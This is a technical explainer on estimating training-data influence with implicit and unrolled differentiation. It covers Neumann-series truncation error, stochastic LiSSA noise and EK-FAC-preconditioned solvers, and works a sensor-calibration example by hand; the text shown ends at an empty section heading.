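# Implicit and unrolled differentiation for estimating training-data influence: the errors from truncated series and early stopping

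## What is being estimated, and where does the inverse of I minus a Jacobian come from?

Training data attribution studies how individual training examples affect what a machine-learning model does. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its average error, or loss, over the examples is small. The direct way to measure one example's contribution is to delete it, train again and compare the two models. Doing this for each of a million examples would take a million extra training runs, so researchers estimate the outcome with calculus instead. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, distinguish two main strategies. Implicit differentiation uses only the finished model and the fact that the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum. Unrolled differentiation applies the chain rule to the training steps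 that produced the model.

The implicit estimator comes from robust statistics, where it is called the influence function. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly on small problems. A 1980 study by Cook and Weisberg, for example, had 24 data points and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, and most later work on the subject starts from their formula.

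### Influence and response

A small example shows all the quantities involved. Suppose a laboratory calibrates a sensor with twenty readings, ten at input x = −0.1 and ten at x = +0.1. The readings at −0.1 all equal 4. Nine of the readings at +0.1 equal 6, and the tenth is 16, probably a typo for 6. The laboratory fits a straight line, y = a + bx, by minimising half the mean squared error. The best fit to all twenty readings has intercept a = 5.5 and slope b = 15. Without the suspect reading, it has a = 5 and b = 10.

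The influence of an example is the change in some measured output after removing the example and retraining. For the laboratory's prediction at x = 0.3, the full fit gives 10 and the fit without the suspect reading gives 8, so the influence is −2. Neural network training starts from random parameters and visits the data in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters. Bae and colleagues therefore define the influence to be estimated as an average over those random choices.

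Calculus needs something that varies smoothly, and deletion does not. The usual device is to give the example an adjustable extra weight ε and to write θ(ε) for the parameters that minimise

L(θ, ε) = (average loss over all N examples) + (ε/N) × (loss on the example in question).

Setting ε = 0 gives the original problem, and setting ε = −1 removes the example. (Koh and Liang leave out the division by N, so in their notation removal corresponds to ε = −1/N.) The response is the derivative of θ(ε) at ε = 0, and its negative is a first-order prediction of how removing the example changes θ.

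For the suspect reading, the response is 0.45 for the intercept and 4.5 for the slope, as the next derivation confirms. The predicted effect of removing it is therefore −0.45 and −4.5, against true changes of −0.5 and −5. At x = 0.3, the predicted change in output is −1.8, against a true change of −2. The derivative is exact, so the 10% shortfall comes from extrapolating along the tangent line from ε = 0 to ε = −1 while the true path curves. In linear regression, this relative shortfall equals the point's leverage, here 2/20, and it shrinks as the dataset grows.

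### The formula from the zero-gradient condition

At a minimum the gradient of the loss is zero. Since θ(ε) is the minimiser for every ε, the gradient stays at zero as ε changes. A small increase in ε disturbs the gradient in two ways. It adds a direct contribution of (1/N) g, where g is the gradient of the loss on the example in question. It also moves the parameters, and that changes the gradient by H times the movement, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The two effects have to cancel:

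H · dθ/dε + (1/N) g = 0, so dθ/dε = −(1/N) H⁻¹ g.

In the calibration example, H is diagonal, with entries 1 for the intercept and 0.01 for the slope (the average of x²). The line predicts 7 where the record has 16, an error of −9, so g = (−9, −0.9). Dividing by the curvatures gives (−9, −90), and multiplying by −1/20 gives (0.45, 4.5). The slope's gradient is ten times smaller than the intercept's, yet the slope moves ten times further because the loss has a hundred times less curvature in that direction. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points, and here the other nineteen readings offer little resistance to a change of slope.

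*Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (Blondel, Berthet and colleagues, 2021) gives the conditions of the implicit function theorem. If a set of equations holds at some point, varies smoothly and has an invertible matrix of derivatives there, then the solution is a differentiable function of the inputs nearby. For influence, the equations set the gradient to zero and the matrix is the Hessian, H. Koh and Liang ensure that H is invertible by assuming a strictly convex loss with a positive-definite Hessian, which means a single bowl-shaped minimum that curves upward in every direction. Linear regression with enough varied data satisfies this assumption, but neural networks in general do not.

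The derivation does not depend on how training reached the minimum. Blondel and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, because one can add the formula to any existing solver without rewriting the solver.

### The same formula from a fixed point of training

The second derivation does mention a training algorithm. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a multiple α of the gradient, α being the learning rate. One step is the map

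Φ(θ, ε) = θ − α∇L(θ, ε).

At the minimum the gradient vanishes and the step leaves the parameters where they are, so θ(ε) = Φ(θ(ε), ε). Mathematicians call such a point a fixed point. Write r for the response and differentiate both sides with respect to ε:

r = M r + b, where M = ∂Φ/∂θ and b = ∂Φ/∂ε = −(α/N) g.

Collecting the terms in r gives (I − M) r = b, so r = (I − M)⁻¹ b. *On the Iteration Complexity of Hypergradient Computation* (Grazzi, Franceschi and colleagues, 2020) derives this form for general update maps and shows that it reduces to the inverse-Hessian formula when the map is gradient descent on a loss.

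In the equation, b is how far each training step moves the parameters because of the example's extra weight, and M r is the part of the existing displacement r that remains after the step. The response is the displacement at which b exactly replaces what the step removes. With α = 0.5, one step of the calibration fit keeps half of any displacement in the intercept and 99.5% of any displacement in the slope. The extra weight moves the intercept by 0.225 and the slope by 0.0225 per step. Dividing these by the fractions lost per step, 0.5 and 0.005, gives 0.45 and 4.5 again.

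The agreement holds for any positive learning rate α. Differentiating Φ gives M = I − αH, so I − M = αH, and the α in this matrix cancels the α in b, as Blondel and colleagues point out.

The Jacobian in "I minus a Jacobian" is M, the derivative of the update step. It is easy to use H by mistake, since H is the Jacobian of the gradient. In the calibration example, I − H has diagonal entries 0 and 0.99, so it has no inverse. The mistake is easier to make with papers that fix α = 1 in their derivations, such as *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019). Then M = I − H, and the matrix to invert is I − M = I − (I − H) = H.

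The second form also applies where nothing is being minimised, as when Grazzi and colleagues use it for networks whose internal state is the fixed point of a map. It also connects the implicit formula to unrolling, because (I − M)⁻¹ can be expanded in powers of M, which resemble repeated training steps. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) accordingly places the fixed-point method between the two families. The second form also gives a limit on the size of the response. Grazzi and colleagues prove that if each step shrinks every displacement to at most a fraction q of its size, with q below 1, then (I − M)⁻¹ magnifies a vector by at most 1/(1 − q). For the calibration fit, q is 0.995 and the bound is 200, and a vector in the slope direction is magnified by exactly that factor.

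### The link to hyperparameter tuning

Researchers developed much of this theory to tune hyperparameters, which are settings that training itself does not adjust, such as the strength of a penalty on large parameters. Tuning them is a bilevel optimisation problem, in which the inner problem trains the model for given settings and the outer problem changes the settings to lower the loss on held-out data. Solving the outer problem by gradient descent requires the derivative of the trained parameters with respect to the settings, which is the derivative above with a hyperparameter in place of ε.

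Influence is the case in which the hyperparameter is one example's weight and the outer loss is the measured output. Lorraine and colleagues list weights on individual loss terms as possible hyperparameters, and *FOSSIL* (2025), a method for learning from small and unbalanced datasets, uses the implicit formula to tune example weights. Theorems about these "hypergradients" therefore apply to influence whenever their assumptions hold.

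Attribution needs more accuracy than tuning, however. A tuning procedure recomputes its gradient many times, so a roughly correct direction can be enough, whereas attribution relies on a single calculation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar contrast with ordinary optimisers, for which another step that takes little compute is often more useful than a precise one.

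### Working without the Hessian

The Hessian in the calibration example is small enough to invert by hand. For a model with p parameters, H has p² entries, so a language model with 7 billion parameters would need about 5 × 10¹⁹, far more than any computer could store. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reports that forming such a matrix takes on the order of Np² operations and inverting it takes on the order of p³.

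The formula needs only the product of H⁻¹ with a vector, which can be approximated using products of H with vectors. Hv is the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the dot product between the loss gradient and a fixed vector v, so it can be computed without storing H. Koh and Liang credit this technique to Pearlmutter (1994) and note that, for a single example, it takes about as long as computing a gradient. An iterative solver then approximates the vector u that satisfies Hu = v, using one such product per iteration. Conjugate gradient is the textbook choice, and the truncated series in powers of M is the usual one for large networks.

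Memory can still limit the calculation. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) reports that this forces the solver to estimate H from one training example at a time, which reduces accuracy. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) approximates part of the calculation with finite differences, so each product takes three forward passes and one backward pass through the network. Their code handles 7-billion-parameter models on a single machine with four graphics processors.

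Because H is symmetric, one can solve a single linear system for the output of interest and reuse the result for every training example. Solving a separate system for each example would take far too much compute. In the calibration example, the gradient of the prediction at x = 0.3 is (1, 0.3), and multiplying it by H⁻¹ gives (1, 30). The estimated effect of removing a reading is the dot product of this vector with that reading's g, divided by N. For the suspect reading, it is −36/20 = −1.8, as before. Every training example still needs its own gradient, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reports that computing these gradients for a whole pretraining corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining itself.

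### Damping, Gauss-Newton, EK-FAC and a way to keep score

Practical estimators usually add a damping constant λ to every eigenvalue of H before inverting it. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of the matrix's principal directions, so damping keeps nearly flat directions from producing very large responses. In the calibration example, λ = 0.01 halves the slope response from 4.5 to 2.25 and hardly changes the intercept response. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) show in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that damping amounts to adding a penalty on the squared distance from the original parameters, so a damped estimate predicts the result of retraining with that penalty.

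Koh and Liang needed damping for their test on a neural network, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits with 2,616 parameters that had not converged after 500,000 training steps. With λ = 0.01, predicted and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86 over the 100 most influential examples. This is a good result, but the conditions were fairly favourable. Retraining started from the already trained parameters and ran for 30,000 steps, and an estimator based only on the neighbourhood of those parameters is most likely to be accurate there.

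A small λ is not enough when the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues, as it can when training stops short of a minimum. Most current work therefore replaces H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs but drops the curvature of the outputs as a function of the parameters. If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared error and cross-entropy are, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. In linear regression it equals H.

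EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix in a form that takes far less memory to store and less compute to invert. It ignores interactions between layers, builds each layer's block from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then refits the eigenvalues. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it stores about 3 million numbers instead of 10¹². *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied it to models of up to 52 billion parameters, though only to one type of layer, and *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) still builds on the damped Gauss-Newton matrix and EK-FAC. The approximation introduces a fixed bias. Wang and colleagues observe that extra computation does not improve an EK-FAC estimate,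 whereas an iterative solver keeps getting closer to the exact answer.

Researchers mostly compare estimators using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They draw random subsets of the training data, 100 of them in the 2024 study by Bae and colleagues, and retrain on each subset several times. The estimator predicts each subset's effect by adding up the scores of its examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the measured outputs, averaged over many test queries. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for guesswork. Because the LDS depends only on order, halving every influence estimate would not change it.

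### Three ways of stopping early

Papers use "truncation" or "early stopping" for three situations that need separate symbols. T is the number of training steps actually run. A small T changes the trained model. After 100 steps from zero with α = 0.5, the calibration line has reached its final intercept of 5.5, but its slope is only about 5.9, compared with 15 after full training. Practitioners often stop training large networks early to save computation or avoid overfitting.

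J is the number of terms kept in the series for (I − M)⁻¹. The solver computes this series after training, so a small J makes the inverse less accurate but does not change the model.

W is the number of final training steps through which unrolled differentiation applies the chain rule. The model is still trained for all T steps, but the derivative leaves out any effect the example had before the last W. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) studies this shortcut, whose main advantage is that only the last W sets of parameters need to be stored. When W = 1, the calculation needs no update Jacobians, as *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) notes. In attribution, an example used only before the last W steps gets a response of exactly zero, however much it affected the trained model.

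An implicit estimate thus involves T, and also J if it uses the series. An unrolled estimate involves T and W. Published notation varies. Grazzi and colleagues write t for the training steps and k for the solver's iterations, while *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* uses K for the window length.

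## How does a truncated Neumann series approximate the inverse, and what does it leave out?

The implicit formula needs u = H⁻¹v, where v is the gradient of either the training example or the measured output. The Neumann series replaces the inverse with a sum of powers of the update Jacobian M = I − αH:

H⁻¹v = α(v + Mv + M²v + M³v + ...).

This is the matrix form of the geometric series 1/(1 − m) = 1 + m + m² + ..., and it converges if all eigenvalues of M are below 1 in absolute value. When the eigenvalues of H are all positive and the largest is L, the series converges for any α between 0 and 2/L. If H has a negative eigenvalue, the series diverges. α is a setting of the solver and can differ from the learning rate used to train the model.

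### A loop of Hessian-vector products

No program needs to compute the powers of M. For any vector t, Mt = t − αHt, so each term follows from the previous one with a single Hessian-vector product:

1. Set t = v and s = v.
2. Replace t with t − αHt.
3. Add t to s.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until s contains J terms, then return αs.

The loop takes J − 1 Hessian-vector products and stores only a few vectors the size of the model.

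Small errors in this loop can change the answer greatly. *On Training Implicit Meta-Learning With Applications to Inductive Weighing in Consistency Regularization* (2023) points out a sign error in the preprint by Lorraine and colleagues, whose pseudocode subtracts each new term in step 3 instead of adding it. For a direction with curvature 0.01 and α = 0.5, the faulty loop converges to −99 times v instead of 100 times v. Several papers also omit the final multiplication by α. The version Zhu and Cangelosi describe, for example, converges to the solution divided by α. The missing factor doesn't change the ranking of training examples, but with α = 0.001 it makes every influence a thousand times too large.

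The same calculation can be written as u ← u − α(Hu − v), starting from u = 0. This is gradient descent on the quadratic function ½uᵀHu − uᵀv, whose minimum is at H⁻¹v, and J steps produce exactly the first J terms of the series. At an optimum, J terms also match unrolling J steps of training. Wang and colleagues note that public implementations usually start from u = v instead of zero. The first estimate is then the dot product of the two gradients, which includes no curvature.

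### The exact truncation error

Write S for the truncated sum I + M + ... + M^(J−1). Multiplying S by M raises every power by one, so in S − MS everything cancels except the first term of S and the last term of MS:

(I − M)S = I − M^J.

Since I − M = αH, multiplying both sides by H⁻¹ gives

αS = H⁻¹(I − M^J).

The truncated estimate αSv therefore differs from H⁻¹v by exactly H⁻¹M^J v.

To bound this error, let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of H and ρ the contraction factor. Multiplying a vector by H⁻¹ lengthens it by at most a factor of 1/μ, and multiplying it by M^J scales it by at most ρ^J, so the error is at most ρ^J‖v‖/μ. If α is no larger than 1/L, the eigenvalues of M all lie between 0 and 1 − αμ, so ρ = 1 − αμ, and the error equals the bound when v lies in the flattest direction. Zhu and Cangelosi reach the same result by adding up the omitted terms. *IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues,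 2026), which presents a method for tracing failures of neural-network controllers to their training demonstrations, gives a version for the damped problem with λ in place of μ.

Badly conditioned problems, where the condition number L/μ is large, need many terms. With α = 1/L, the fraction of the answer missing in the flattest direction after J terms is (1 − μ/L)^J. To reduce this to 1%, J has to be about 4.6 times the condition number. A condition number of 10⁴ requires about 46,000 terms, and each further factor of ten in accuracy adds another 23,000.

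Steep directions converge much sooner. As *Series of Hessian-Vector Products for Tractable Saddle-Free Newton Optimisation of Neural Networks* (2023) explains for a related series, the matrix sum splits into one ordinary geometric series per eigenvector, and the series for large eigenvalues converge fastest. In a direction with curvature σ, the truncated Neumann series multiplies v by

(1/σ) × [1 − (1 − ασ)^J],

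where the exact inverse would multiply it by 1/σ.

The calibration fit has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. With α = 0.5 and J = 100, the series correctly multiplies the intercept component by 1, to many decimal places, but multiplies the slope component by 39.4 instead of 100. For the suspect reading, this gives a slope response of 1.77 instead of 4.5 and a predicted change of −0.98 at x = 0.3. The complete influence formula gives −1.8, and refitting gives −2. Getting the slope to within 1% would take 919 terms, or 459 with α = 1.

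The residual r = v − Hu is a practical check on the approximation because it takes only one more Hessian-vector product, whereas the error formula contains the inverse that the solver is meant to avoid computing. Rao, Jiang and Xu (2025) use the residual in *SG-OIF*, a method for estimating influence during training, to decide how far to trust an estimate. They prove that the error in u is at most ‖r‖/μ. They also prove that the K most influential examples stay the same if every score is off by less than half the gap between the K-th true score and the next.

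The division by μ is necessary because the residual can be small even when the error is large. In the calibration example with v = (1, 0.01), the exact solution is (1, 1). After 100 terms the estimate is (1, 0.394), but the residual is only 0.6% of the length of v. A program that accepts any residual below 1% would accept this estimate, although its slope component is 61% too small. For a neural network μ is rarely available, but the damping constant λ can replace it if the curvature matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

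### Truncation as extra damping

Another way to describe the missing part is as damping. According to *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (2022), truncating the series has roughly the effect of adding 1/(αJ) to every eigenvalue before inverting:

α(I + M + ... + M^(J−1)) ≈ (H + I/(αJ))⁻¹.

Wang and colleagues derive this by replacing (1 − ασ)^J with exp(−ασJ), which is accurate for small ασ, and then replacing the resulting curve with a simpler one of similar shape. If x = ασJ, the series recovers about 1 − e^(−x) of the exact response, and the damped inverse recovers x/(1 + x). Both fractions are close to x when x is small and close to 1 when x is large. If the solver already uses a damping constant λ, the implied total damping is λ + 1/(αJ).

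In the calibration example with J = 100, the implied damping is 1/(0.5 × 100) = 0.02. In the slope direction, the damped inverse is then 1/(0.01 + 0.02) = 33.3, while the truncated series gives 39.4. The table below gives the same comparison for other values of J.

| Terms J | Implied damping | Truncated series, slope direction | Damped inverse, slope direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
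| 100 | 0.02 | 39.4 | 33.3 |
| 360 | 0.0056 | 83.5 | 64.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| Exact inverse | 0 | 100 | 100 |

For a long series, the relative gap is widest near x = 1.8, where the damped inverse is about 23% below the series. The gap can reach 28% with J = 5 and 50% with J = 1. The damped inverse is always below the series when α is at most 1/L, so it exaggerates the truncation error in any one direction. At J = 1,000, for example, the series is within 1% of the right answer, while the damping formula gives a shortfall of 17%. An influence score, however, adds up contributions from many directions, some positive and some negative, so the 23% limit per direction does not bound the error in the score, and a guarantee requires the exact identity.

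The approximation is still useful for judging published settings quickly. *Meta Approach to Data Augmentation Optimization* (2020), which tunes the random distortions applied to training images, uses α = 0.001 and J = 5, which implies a damping of 200. In every direction with curvature well below 200, the series just multiplies v by about 0.005, so the inverse has almost no effect on the result. That may be accurate enough for tuning.

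Li and colleagues estimate influence with five terms and an explicit damping of 0.01. Their analysis takes α = 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue, so five terms imply a damping of L/5, which is much larger than 0.01 unless L is very small. Truncation error is not uniform, because truncation shrinks the flat directions and leaves the steep ones unchanged, whereas their argument that a ranking of training examples is fairly robust concerns uniform error. Their method still ranked every faulty demonstration above every sound one in a pendulum task with 5% corrupted data, but detecting corrupted data is probably a more forgiving test than predicting the result of retraining.

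### Noise from mini-batches

The steps so far have used the exact H, which requires a pass through all the training data each time. For large datasets, practical solvers instead estimate H from a small random batch, drawing a new one at every step. The standard solver of this kind is LiSSA, the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm. *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time* (2016) introduced it to train convex models, and Koh and Liang reused the part that estimates an inverse. Wang and colleagues report that conjugate gradient, the textbook alternative, tends to work badly when the products with H are noisy.

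LiSSA runs the J-step loop R times, with new batches each time, and averages the results. People often skip the averaging by setting R = 1. According to *Stochastic Second-Order Optimization via von Neumann Series* (2016), LiSSA's inventors did this in their own experiments, and Wang and colleagues do the same.

Random batches do not bias the sum if the factors within each term are independent. For example, M²v becomes (I − αH₁)(I − αH₂)v, where H₁ and H₂ come from different batches. The average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages, so this estimate averages to M²v. Squaring a single sampled factor would add that factor's variance. Gong, Hao and Liu (2025), in *On the Convergence of Adam-Type Algorithm for Bilevel Optimization under Unbounded Smoothness*, draw new samples for every factor of every term, which takes J(J − 1)/2 samples for J terms. LiSSA needs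 only one batch per step because it reuses a batch in different terms but never twice in the same term.

The average squared error of LiSSA therefore has two separate parts:

‖H⁻¹M^J v‖² + (variance of one run)/R.

The error consists of truncation bias and sampling variance. Averaging more runs or using larger batches reduces the variance but not the bias, which shrinks only with a longer series or a better choice of α.

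The variance can also grow without limit while the average converges. Suppose a model has one parameter, and one training example in ten has curvature 10 while the rest have none, so the average curvature is 1. With α = 0.5 and a batch of one example, each step multiplies the error by 1 nine times out of ten and by −4 otherwise. The average factor is 0.5, so the mean error halves at every step. But the average squared factor is 2.5, so the expected squared error grows more than 9,000-fold in ten steps. Averaging ten runs would divide this by only ten. A batch of four reduces the average squared factor to 0.81, and the solver converges.

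Klochkov and Liu prove a general version of this. If α is below 1/(L + λ), the error of the average estimate shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − αλ per step, whatever the batch size. For the squared error, they require every eigenvalue of

(I − α(H + λI))² + α²(E[H̃²] − H²)

to be at most 1 − δ for some positive δ, where H̃ is the estimate of H from one batch and E denotes an average over batches. The first part of the expression is the contraction that exact products would give, and the second is the extra spread from sampling. When the condition holds, the squared error falls geometrically towards a floor of at most α²Δ/δ, where Δ is the average squared length of (H − H̃)u at the exact solution u. Running the solver longer does not lower this floor. Larger batches do, and so does a smaller α, at the price of slower convergence. Klochkov and Liu also construct a small classification problem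 in which the average estimate converges and the expected squared error goes to infinity.

They recommend α = 1/(L + λ) and a batch size of at least C × Tr(H)/L, where the trace Tr(H) is the sum of all eigenvalues and C is a constant of around 2. The rule applies to the Gauss-Newton matrix and rests on assumptions about how gradients vary, including that gradients for different tokens (the word pieces a language model predicts) in one text are mostly uncorrelated. The user can estimate both Tr(H) and L using only products with random vectors, which avoids a long search over settings. They recommend the following settings for λ = 5.

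| Model | Estimated L | Largest α | Smallest batch | Fewest steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 270 | 0.003 | 100 | 150 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 470 | 0.002 | 5 | 200 |
| OPT 1.3B (text) | 780 | 0.001 | 30 | 500 |
| Llama-1 7B (text) | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B (text) | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 | 2,000 |

For the language models, the batch size counts tokens, so a single passage of text is enough. The entry of 5 for ResNet-50 looks like a mistake, since Klochkov and Liu's reported trace and eigenvalue give a batch size of nearly 90. Their simplified error formula also omits the theorem's factor of 1/δ. This factor is about 28 for ResNet-18 with λ = 5, so the noise floor may be considerably higher than that formula gives.

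Two experiments support the general approach. In the first, Klochkov and Liu ran LiSSA on ResNet-18 with batches of 200, 100 and 10, averaging ten runs for the smallest size so that it used as much data as the batch of 100. The estimated influence on 500 test images settled faster with the two larger sizes, which fits the theory that averaging does not fully make up for batches that are too small.

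The second experiment compared LiSSA with actual fine-tuning for 25 training images. The fine-tuning objective penalised changes in the parameters and in the network's outputs, so that the damped Gauss-Newton formula approximates its solution. For some images the two methods agreed closely, and for others both gave values near zero. For a third group, both gave large values that disagreed. Klochkov and Liu suggest that fine-tuning had moved these models too far for a quadratic approximation to hold, in which case a better solver would not have helped.

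The short running times in the table depend on heavy damping. Klochkov and Liu's estimate of the trace for Llama-1 is about 40,000, so at most 8,000 of its 7 billion eigenvalues can exceed 5. In almost every direction, the damping constant determines the response rather than the curvature of the loss. Even with heavy damping, the recommended numbers of steps leave out roughly 8% to 14% of the damped answer in directions with no curvature. Lower damping would keep more of the curvature information but require more steps.

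### Preconditioning with EK-FAC

The series is slow because a single step size α has to suit every direction. It must be small enough for the steepest direction, and the flattest then barely moves. A preconditioner addresses this by rescaling each step with an approximate inverse of the curvature. Wang and colleagues use EK-FAC for this purpose in a solver they call ASTRA. Each step is

u ← u − α(P + λI)⁻¹[(H̃ + λI)u − v],

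where P is the EK-FAC approximation and H̃ is the Gauss-Newton matrix for the current mini-batch. (Wang and colleagues allow the two damping constants to differ but set them equal in their main experiments.)

The expression in square brackets averages to zero at the exact damped solution for any P, so errors in EK-FAC affect how fast the solver converges but not the solution it converges to. If the solver starts from zero with α = 1, its first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC estimate, and later steps correct it. Rao and colleagues give the matching error formula for α = 1 and no noise, with powers of I − P⁻¹H in place of powers of M.

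Even a rough preconditioner greatly reduces the number of steps needed in the calibration example. Suppose P overestimates the steep curvature by 25%, at 1.25, and underestimates the flat curvature by 20%, at 0.008. With α = 0.5, each step leaves 60% of the intercept's error and 37.5% of the slope's. Ten steps bring both within 1% of the right answer, while the plain series takes 919 terms at the same α.

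Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC on its own has a much smaller error than LiSSA for large models, because it needs no iteration. Their analysis assumes that EK-FAC has the same eigenvectors as the true matrix and gets only the eigenvalues wrong. This assumption leaves out part of EK-FAC's error, including the part that comes from ignoring interactions between layers, so only experiments can settle the comparison.

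Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on two small regression datasets, subsets of three image datasets, and a small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They scored the estimates with the LDS, using 100 random halves of each training set and 100 test queries. This involved retraining from 1,000 models for GPT-2 to 10,000 for each regression dataset. ASTRA and plain EK-FAC used the same damping, so differences in score should mostly reflect how accurately each method approximates the inverse.

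ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations, while the plain stochastic series made slow progress. This comparison used one arbitrary query in each of four of these settings, with the best of six learning rates for each solver. ASTRA was also easier to tune, because a learning rate of 0.01 worked best in all four settings, whereas the best rate for the plain series ranged from 0.01 to 1. ASTRA requires computing EK-FAC as well as running the extra iterations, but a user who wants EK-FAC influence scores has to compute it anyway.

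More accurate solutions generally gave better predictions. Influence functions computed with ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings with a single trained model, and averaging over several models trained from different random starts often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain over EK-FAC was for ResNet-9, a small convolutional network trained on 3,072 images from CIFAR-10, where ASTRA scored 0.6 and EK-FAC 0.25 with averaging. EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, such as that derivatives at different image positions are uncorrelated, and ASTRA can correct the resulting errors.

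On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, ASTRA's advantage became much clearer after averaging over models. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that randomness in training, not the solver, was the main limit there. They also apply ASTRA to SOURCE, the approximate unrolling method that Bae and colleagues proposed in 2024. SOURCE divides training into segments, and one part of the calculation for each segment resembles a truncated Neumann series. Solving that part with ASTRA improved the LDS in most settings. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that refining the other part, which carries an effect from one segment to the next, would also help.

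### Do the flat directions matter?

Klochkov and Liu speculate that in language models, steep directions may reflect features common to most text, such as sentence structure, and flat ones more specific content. If so, leaving out the flat directions loses useful information, whereas it would do no harm and might even help if they contained only noise. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, and compared the gradients of all twenty in OPT 1.3B, with and without the inverse. Applying the inverse lowered the similarity between unrelated sentences, so the paraphrases stood out more clearly. This is weak evidence, because the test is small and its reported step size, 0.003, is more than twice the limit implied by their own estimate of L.

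Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test on MNIST and FashionMNIST. They used the EK-FAC eigenvectors to define five nested sets of directions, with eigenvalues above 0.1, 0.01, and so on down to 0.00001. As each solver ran, they repeatedly projected its current solution onto each set, computed influence scores from the projected vector and measured the LDS. They lowered the damping to 0.0001 so that it would not hide the effect of the flat directions.

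Keeping only the steep directions reduced the LDS substantially. With the plain series, the solution converged early in the steep directions, as the error formula predicts, but the LDS kept rising as the flatter directions converged, so stopping early would have missed this improvement. ASTRA showed the same pattern to a much smaller degree, because preconditioning makes the directions converge at more similar rates.

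Wang and colleagues point out that the low damping in this test made ASTRA's advantage over the plain series larger than in their main experiments. The test also used approximate eigenvectors and small fully connected networks. For these networks, at least, the directions that a truncated series leaves out contained much of the information needed to predict the results of retraining.

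## How does unrolled differentiation work, and what does it cost?

Unrolled differentiation treats the training run as a function from the example weight ε to the final parameters and differentiates it one training step at a time.

Most networks train with some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD draws a random batch of B examples and moves the parameters against the batch's average gradient. The learning rate can change during training, so write η(t) for its value at step t. To follow one example, Bae and colleagues multiply its gradient by 1 + ε wherever it occurs:

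θ(t+1) = θ(t) − (η(t)/B) × (sum of the batch's gradients, with the example's own gradient multiplied by 1 + ε).

A change in ε affects this step in two ways. It changes the weight of the example's gradient, and it has already changed θ(t) through earlier steps. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives a recursion for the response r:

r(t+1) = M(t) r(t) − (η(t)/B) c(t) g(t), where M(t) = I − η(t)H(t) and r(0) = 0.

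H(t) is the Hessian of the batch's average loss at θ(t), g(t) is the example's gradient there, and c(t) is the number of times the example appears in the batch, usually 0 or 1. The first term is what remains of the existing displacement, and the second is what the example adds at this step. If every batch contains the whole dataset and M stays constant, the recursion is the same as iterating r = Mr + b from zero.

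Substituting the recursion into itself gives a sum over the training steps:

r(T) = − Σ (η(t)/B) c(t) M(T−1) M(T−2) ⋯ M(t+1) g(t).

Only steps that use the example contribute to the sum, and each contribution is multiplied by the Jacobians of all later updates. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) bases its estimator, SGD-influence, on this sum.

### Three steps by hand

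Suppose the laboratory fits its calibration line with SGD, starting from a = b = 0 with η = 0.5. Each batch has one reading at x = −0.1 and one at x = +0.1, so M is the same as for full gradient descent, with diagonal entries 0.5 and 0.995. The suspect reading of 16 is in the first and third batches. The second batch contains the ordinary readings 4 and 6.

In the first step, the line predicts 0 where the record has 16, so g = (−16, −1.6) and the push is −(0.5/2)g = (4, 0.4). The second step adds no push, and the response shrinks to (2, 0.398). By then the line has reached a = 5 and b = 0.35, so its error on the suspect reading is about −10.97, and the third push is (2.74, 0.274).

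| Step | Left from earlier steps | New push | Response after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (4, 0.4) | (4, 0.4) |
| 2 | (2, 0.398) | none | (2, 0.398) |
| 3 | (1, 0.396) | (2.74, 0.274) | (3.74, 0.670) |

The predicted effect of removing the reading is therefore −3.74 for the intercept and −0.67 for the slope. Repeating the three steps without the reading gives actual changes of −4.25 and −0.72. The prediction underestimates both changes because removing the reading from the first batch also changes the gradients in the third. If the reading had appeared only once, the prediction would have been exact, since each step is linear in the parameters when the loss is quadratic.

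The rerun sets the suspect reading's weight to zero and leaves the batches otherwise unchanged. Deleting the reading from the file and reshuffling would also change the order of all the others, and the derivative does not account for that change. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source attribution library whose training program, for this reason, removes examples by setting their weights to zero.

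### Forward and reverse accumulation

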